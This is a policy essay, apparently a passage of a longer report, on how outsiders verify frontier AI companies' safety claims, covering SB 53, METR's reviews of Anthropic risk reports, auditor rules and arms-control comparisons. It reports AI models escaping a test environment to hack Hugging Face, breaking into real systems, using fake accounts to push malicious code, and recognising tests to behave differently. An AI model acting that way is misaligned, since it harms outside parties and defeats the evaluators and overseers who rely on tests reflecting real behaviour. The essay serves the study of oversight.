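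The example supports the advocacy group's argument, though "egregious" is slightly inaccurate because the law is likely to catch breaches that become visible, whether or not they are the worst ones. The audit that lawmakers removed would have compared the company's conduct with its protocol, so it would have caught the missing days of testing. It might not have caught the problem if the company had promised only two days of testing in its framework.

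### The Carnegie Endowment's defence of the law

A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement such laws, gave a more favourable account. According to the report, SB 53 trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims".

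The statute supports this only weakly. The state can read incident reports and summaries, and it can sue, but SB 53 does not let it enter a company's offices, test a model or demand the records behind a summary. The attorney general can investigate suspected wrongdoing under other powers and could presumably obtain the unredacted documents that way. INF inspectors, however, visited missile bases routinely, without first needing to suspect a violation, and these visits gave an honest government a way to show that it was complying.

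The word "verifiable" does appear in the statute's instructions to the Department of Technology. When the department recommends updates to the definitions of covered models and companies, it must aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. This is sensible, because the working group had warned that rules fail when companies decide for themselves whether the rules apply to them. But the provision doesn't address whether companies' safety claims are true, since it concerns only which companies must make them.

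Ziosi and colleagues say that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. That assessment fits the statute better than their description of what it already does.

Several of the contributors have close ties to the subject. Scott Singer, the lead writer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report, which Cuéllar helped to lead. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is now at OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, is now at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. All three finished their work on the report before they moved. These ties are a reason to read the report's praise of the law alongside the law itself, but the report's call for stronger assessment does not favour the industry.

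### The Hugging Face breach

The first big test came in July 2026. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Under the law's definitions, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The July 2025 wording also covered loss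 of control that caused financial or property damage, so the breach would probably have qualified under that version if it cost Hugging Face anything.

Wiener argued that Newsom should have signed the original SB 1047. But the narrow definition of an incident also follows the working group's advice to start with a short list of harms. The legislature did not follow the group's accompanying advice to consider letting an agency widen the list. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not the definition of an incident, so any change to that definition must go through the legislature. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

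California could act against OpenAI without an incident report. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to the company at the end of September. Bonta sued in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) states the central allegation, that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the safety claims at issue as allegedly deceptive.

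If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to compare what OpenAI said about its safeguards with the company's internal records. That would be full verification, but it would come after the breach, as it did with tobacco.

### Auditors in California, New York and Illinois

When the working group finished its report in June 2025, lawmakers in New York and Illinois were considering bills that included yearly third-party audits. Both states have since enacted frontier AI laws, which Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 inspired. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to all three states' laws. Audits are not among these shared elements, so a state that wants them has to add them to the Californian model.

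California has started to address the shortage of auditors that led the Assembly committee to choose 2030. Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

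Neither bill requires a developer to hire one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the framework a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits, and said safety audits work best when they have a defined standard to audit against. OpenAI welcomed the bills but said it would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments.

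## Outside checks of AI companies' safety claims

SB 53 gives outsiders no right to inspect AI companies, so for now outsiders mostly check the companies' safety claims by invitation. The most prominent invited evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 35 staff.

An outside check works only if the company's claim is precise enough that evidence could show it to be false. The assessor needs access to the models, the records and the staff who can explain them, and must be free to publish unfavorable findings. There must also be a standard for judging those findings and a consequence if the company falls short.

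Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' current statements about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. An INF Treaty inspector could disprove a declaration by finding a single undeclared missile, but no single observation can disprove the statement that a risk is "low". A company could instead claim that it reviews every record of its internal AI agents' work within a day. An outsider with the logs could disprove that by finding one record it had not reviewed in time.

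### METR's review of a "low" risk

In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* on the models it had as of 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as low. In February it had rated this risk as very low.

Anthropic supports the rating with eight numbered claims about the models' abilities, their aims and the safeguards around them. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly. It also considers severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour "very unlikely". It bases this judgment on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models and tests of their behaviour. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a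 catastrophe.

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and called their work "relatively lightweight". They relied only on the internal version of the report, which contains material that Anthropic left out of the public version. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a year earlier, the evaluators had also received written answers and interviewed staff.

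METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that the methods behind the assessment would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The argument from limited ability weakens as models become more capable, so METR's agreement about the July models is only weak evidence that the risk from their successors is low.

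The reviewers based this judgement partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public report. These led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The reviewers could tell readers this, but readers could not judge the examples for themselves.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its feedback. That counts in Anthropic's favour, since the review was critical. But a veto makes a series of reviews harder to interpret, because readers see only the ones the company allowed.

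METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Opus 4.6 model automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the claim, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It also found errors in the report, including a missing answer in a staff survey that Anthropic had counted as a "no".

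### More access, more redaction

A METR team began receiving "employee-like access" at Anthropic on 15 October and will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would get desks and badges and could publish key findings without editorial control. Before these changes, outside teams often worked remotely and on limited terms. When METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI at first planned to give it two days on the premises but later invited the investigators back twice.

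Greater access soon led to a sharper disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's commentary (Brinsa, 2026), reports that Anthropic told the public the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it sounded more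 certain than the private one, and only someone who had read both could have noticed.

The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the drawback of this arrangement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. INF inspectors faced restrictions too, but their government at least received prints of the photographs their escorts took. METR's readers cannot see the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

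Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is friendly to the companies. Outsiders would still have to trust METR not to lie, but they could disagree with its reasoning.

Outside scrutiny can also be useful before the evaluator has found anything. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. A fourth came to light because staff assembling material for METR noticed in August that the search had missed a set of records, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched some 481 million records and found no further cases of similar severity.

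### When a model recognises the test

A model that can recognise a test can mislead even an evaluator with full access. Unlike Volkswagen's test mode, this ability can develop without anyone intending it, because test scenarios often look different from ordinary work.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 independent tests and the model misbehaves in none of them. If the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than about 3% of the time. But suppose the model recognised 90 of the tests and changed its behaviour to pass them. Then only the other ten, which the evaluator usually can't identify, provide evidence about its normal behaviour. Ten passes are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to about 26% at the same confidence level.

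This was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in its March review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic also listed the problem among the limitations of its August report.

A test of Claude Mythos 5 led to a serious incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that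 Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models could tell they were being tested.

Test recognition can also distort results by making a model behave worse. In the four incidents that Anthropic itself found, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue. A model that believes nothing around it is real may do things it would not do to a company it knew was real.

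Models can also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, so evaluators have lost one way to detect this recognition.

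Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants to sample models' behaviour when they don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reviewing random samples of real use does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, but an evaluator looking for rare, catastrophic behaviour can't wait for it to appear in ordinary use.

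### Staff who talk to evaluators

Chiodo also told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", because a million documents are useless to someone who doesn't know which ones matter. It therefore matters what employees are allowed to say.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote that they feared what OpenAI said about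 the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Later that month METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

Outsiders cannot tell which account of the dismissals is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company needs rules about sensitive information, and an employee could break them while talking to an evaluator. But if staff can't tell in advance what they may say, the cautious ones will say less, whatever the company intended. SB 53's whistleblower rules do not clearly cover reports to outside evaluators. The INF rules left less room for such disputes because they specified what escorts had to tell inspectors on arrival. Companies and evaluators could likewise agree in writing on what staff may discuss and who settles disagreements.

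### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made a broader promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord gave no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

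All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for their work. In practice, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Under the timetable, companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due, before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai, who is not the Deven Desai of *Trust But Verify*, runs an audit firm that sells such assessments and would gain from a rule requiring accredited assessors, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

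Accountants use SOC 2 examinations to assess a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality, and a new service combines these examinations with AIUC-1, a certification that includes retesting AI agents every quarter. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. None of these standards specifies how much evidence is enough to conclude that a frontier model will not escape human control. An auditor can confirm that a company runs a monitoring system but has no agreed way to decide whether the system is good enough. The audit that lawmakers deleted from SB 53 would have had much the same weakness.

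The accord also sets no penalty for a bad result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants standards, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems found. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators.

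### Who is independent enough?

METR takes no money from frontier developers. It evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, under an unpaid agreement, although METR (2026) notes that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Working under such an agreement makes METR a "second party" in the California working group's terms.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Gyges says that METR accepts free use of the companies' models, worth a great deal of money, and that some of its funding can be traced to investors in Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, adds that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano,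 who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended.

Embedding evaluators in the companies could make this worse. Chiodo expects them to befriend the people they assess, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who runs a consultancy, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The usual reply is that the field is small and that people who have worked at the companies understand the models best.

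METR's published work gives some support to both sides. It has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in terms that a captured evaluator would probably have avoided. But in each of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk ratings described above, it agreed that the risk was low or very low. Those conclusions may be correct, and a few more evaluators with different funders and social ties would help to show whether they are.

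The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* proposes that companies finance a separate nonprofit, which would fund the evaluators. The money would still come from the industry, but no company could punish a critical evaluator by cancelling its contract. The paper also calls for Congress to authorise an industry body with the power to certify evaluators and enforce rules.

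Staffing is another problem for outside auditors. Anthropic employs thousands of people, and Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Outside reviews also lag behind new models. METR published its misalignment review more than three months after the date the risk report covered, and by then it had already evaluated Mythos 5.1. In that evaluation, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and it had ten working days to run a few tests of its own.

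### Missiles and models

| | INF inspections | Outside checks of AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Object checked | Missiles, launchers and listed sites | Evidence about how models behave and how companies control them |
| Declared baseline | Both governments' lists, in a common format | The company's own risk report |
| Right of entry | Fixed by treaty | By the company's invitation |
| Reciprocity | Each side inspected the other | None |
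| Who pays | Each government paid its own inspectors | The company, under the accord; METR takes no fee |
| Penalty | None in the treaty, but the other side could withdraw | None in the accord; SB 53 allows fines for some false statements |

The greatest difference is that arms-control inspectors counted objects that stayed the same whether or not anyone was watching, while AI evaluators are trying to predict the behaviour of a system that may react to them. Evaluators are also judging a level of risk, and one bad incident is evidence of that level but rarely proof.

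The INF inspectors also worked for a rival that wanted to find violations and had accepted the same inspections at home. Elon Musk has similarly suggested that American and Chinese AI companies test each other's models. A rival would have no reason to be lenient, though it might exaggerate what it found or use the access to learn secrets. Curi reports that some people think the plan is unlikely to happen because the competition is so fierce.

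The arms-control comparison works better for agreements between states, because governments could regulate the chips used to train models instead of judging how safe the models are. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker examined three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder than problems that arms controllers have already managed. That preparation would include developing ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets and building an initial system that governments could expand when they had the political will.

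Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) described how inspectors might check compliance with limits on the computing power used to train AI models. Specialised chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep enough records for an inspector to confirm that the declared training run had produced that snapshot, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock. The tracking is essential because a cap on computing power would still let developers own and use some chips.

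In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of arms control in general, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that agreements are hardest to reach when military and civilian uses of a technology look alike and both are widespread. Inspectors then have to look closely to detect cheating, which exposes more of the other side's secrets. AI fits that description well. The same data centre can train a medical model one month and a military one the next, and someone can copy the finished model on to a few drives. By contrast, the Soviet SS-20 missile had no civilian use, and moving one took a very large vehicle.

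The United States and China discussed AI several times in 2026, but neither government has announced any declarations or inspections that would let the other check its promises. In September they announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.
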